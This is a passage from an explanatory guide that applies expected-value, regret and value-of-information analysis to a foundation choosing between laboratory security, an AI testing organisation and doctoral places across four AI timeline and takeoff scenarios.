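- Doctoral places: 0.20 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.40 × 9 = 4.75

The testing organisation is the best grant in only one of the four futures, but it ranks first overall because it is rarely far behind in the others. The regrets, which don't depend on the odds, show the same thing.

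| Regret | Early, fast takeoff | Early, slow takeoff | Late, fast takeoff | Late, slow takeoff | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory security | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Testing organisation | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Doctoral places | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Some trustees may think an early, fast takeoff is likelier than 20%. Call its chance *p*, and let the other three futures share the rest in the same proportions as before, 25 to 15 to 40. Security does 5 units more good than the testing organisation in an early, fast takeoff. In the other futures it does 1, 1 and 4 units less, a weighted average of 2.5. The two grants are equally good when:

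5*p* = 2.5(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 1/3. The trustees should fund security if *p* is above one third and the testing organisation at any lower value, so someone who says 5% and someone who says 30% can agree on the grant.

Real plans can be much closer to such a threshold. In an early version of the analysis for the Southern Californian water agency, Lempert's group found that the agency should invest in extra efficiency straight away if the scenario in which its plan failed was more than 25% likely. The best estimate was 30%. None of the fixed plans seemed robust, so the analysts and managers developed plans that would add investments later if certain things happened.

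The trustees can also simplify their table by merging the two late futures into one with a 55% chance. Both rank the grants in the same order, with doctoral places first and security last, so once the trustees know that AI will come late, takeoff speed no longer affects their choice. The diversity formula also supports this merger. If the trustees rescale each grant's scores to run from 0 to 1, the two late futures are 0.53 apart, while every other pair is at least 0.82 apart. A set of three would keep both early futures and the late, slow one.

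Merging the two late futures is safe only while their relative odds stay roughly the same, because the grants differ much less in value in one than in the other. If a late, fast takeoff accounted for more than 48 of the 55 percentage points, the security grant would have the highest expected value.

### What it would be worth to know more

Suppose the trustees could learn whether AI will come early or late before they choose. They would fund security if it came early and doctoral places if it came late, for an expected value of:

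(0.20 × 8 + 0.25 × 6) + (0.15 × 6 + 0.40 × 9) = 7.6

Without knowing the timeline, the trustees can expect 5.5 units, so knowing it is worth 2.1. If they learned only the takeoff speed, they would fund security in a fast takeoff and the testing organisation in a slow one. They could then expect 6.35 units, so knowing the takeoff speed is worth 0.85. Knowing both would be worth 2.35, only 0.25 more than knowing the timeline alone. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from the early, slow future, which has a one-in-four chance and in which the trustees would gain 1 unit by switching from security to the testing organisation.

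These figures concern which measures to fund, unlike Cook's estimates. They are upper limits because no study will give the trustees certainty about the date.

The same arithmetic can show whether another variable is worth adding to the set. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments will make companies act on test results. If they do, the testing organisation does 50% more good in every future, and if they don't, it does 50% less. Its expected value is still 5.5, but it is 8.25 if governments are willing and 2.75 if they are unwilling. The trustees would switch to doctoral places if they knew that governments were unwilling, so knowing whether governments are willing is worth 1 unit, more than knowing the takeoff speed. Knowing both the timeline and governments' willingness would be worth about 2.43, slightly more than knowing the timeline and takeoff speed, so on these numbers it is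 a slightly better pair of variables for this foundation.

### Changing one score

Changing one score can change the result. Suppose the trustees decide that other funders would probably set up testing organisations anyway if AI came late and slowly, and lower the testing organisation's score in that future from 6 to 4. Its expected value falls to 4.7, just behind doctoral places at 4.75. Its largest regret remains 5, so a funder who minimises regret would still choose it, but one who maximises expected value would not.

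The break-even odds change even more. The testing organisation was the best grant whenever an early, fast takeoff had less than a one-in-three chance. After this one change, it is best only when that chance is between about 21% and 23%. Doctoral places are better below that range and security is better above it, so the trustees who said 5% and 30% no longer agree on which grant to make.

Scores for the late, slow future have the most influence because it has the highest probability. The measure with the highest expected value changes if, in that future, the testing organisation's score falls below about 4.1, the score for doctoral places rises above about 10.9, or the score for security rises above 4.5. In the late, fast future, by contrast, the score for security would have to rise from 4 to nearly 11 to change the choice.

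### Signposts for these scenarios

Since knowing the timeline is worth much more than knowing the takeoff speed, the trustees should look for signposts that separate early arrival from late. The Centre for Future Generations' definition of automated AI research would be a reasonable signpost. For example, if AI makes research at a leading company three times as fast by the end of 2028, arrival by 2032 becomes much more likely. In November 2026, the AI Futures forecasters estimated a speed-up factor of 1.7.

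If arrival looks early, the trustees also need to know how fast takeoff will be. They could compare how long research took to double in speed with how long it takes to double again. If the second doubling is much quicker, takeoff is probably speeding up. Outsiders can't measure this from published test scores, so the foundation might have to pay someone with access to the companies to do it.

A signpost has to be quite reliable to be useful. Suppose one is equally accurate about the timeline whether AI will come early or late, but provides no information about takeoff speed. With the original scores, its value falls quickly as its accuracy drops.

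| How often it is right | Best grant if it indicates early arrival | Best grant if it indicates late arrival | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Laboratory security | Doctoral places | 2.10 |
| 80% | Laboratory security | Doctoral places | 0.91 |
| 70% | Security or testing (equally good) | Doctoral places | 0.32 |
| 60% | Testing organisation | Testing organisation | 0 |

A signpost that is right 60% of the time gives the trustees some information about AI, but it doesn't help with this decision because they would fund the testing organisation whatever the result.

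### When the scores are guesses

All these figures rest on twelve guessed scores. Nobody has measured how much good a testing organisation does in an early, slow takeoff, and the unit is vague. If the odds are correct and each score has a typical error of 2 points, with errors independent and normally distributed, the testing organisation has only about a 58% chance of being the best of the three grants. Doctoral places have about a 24% chance and security about 18%.

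But choosing the wrong grant may do little harm. When the trustees lowered the testing organisation's score from 6 to 4, it lost first place by only 0.05 units. If all the scores had independent errors of 2 points, learning every true score before choosing would add about 0.4 units on average, a fifth of the gain from knowing the timeline. Many of the errors cancel out, and a small error usually changes the choice only when two grants are almost equally good.

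Errors that affect a whole row are more serious. If the trustees wrongly assumed that governments would be willing to act on test results, all four scores for the testing organisation are too high. Choosing it would then yield 2 units less than choosing doctoral places. The trustees could make a similar mistake about security if companies would have paid for it themselves, or about doctoral places if most of the graduates leave for other work. Past grants provide some evidence on whether these kinds of grant work at all. Before arguing over whether a score should be 6 or 7, the trustees could find out how often a test result has changed what a company released.
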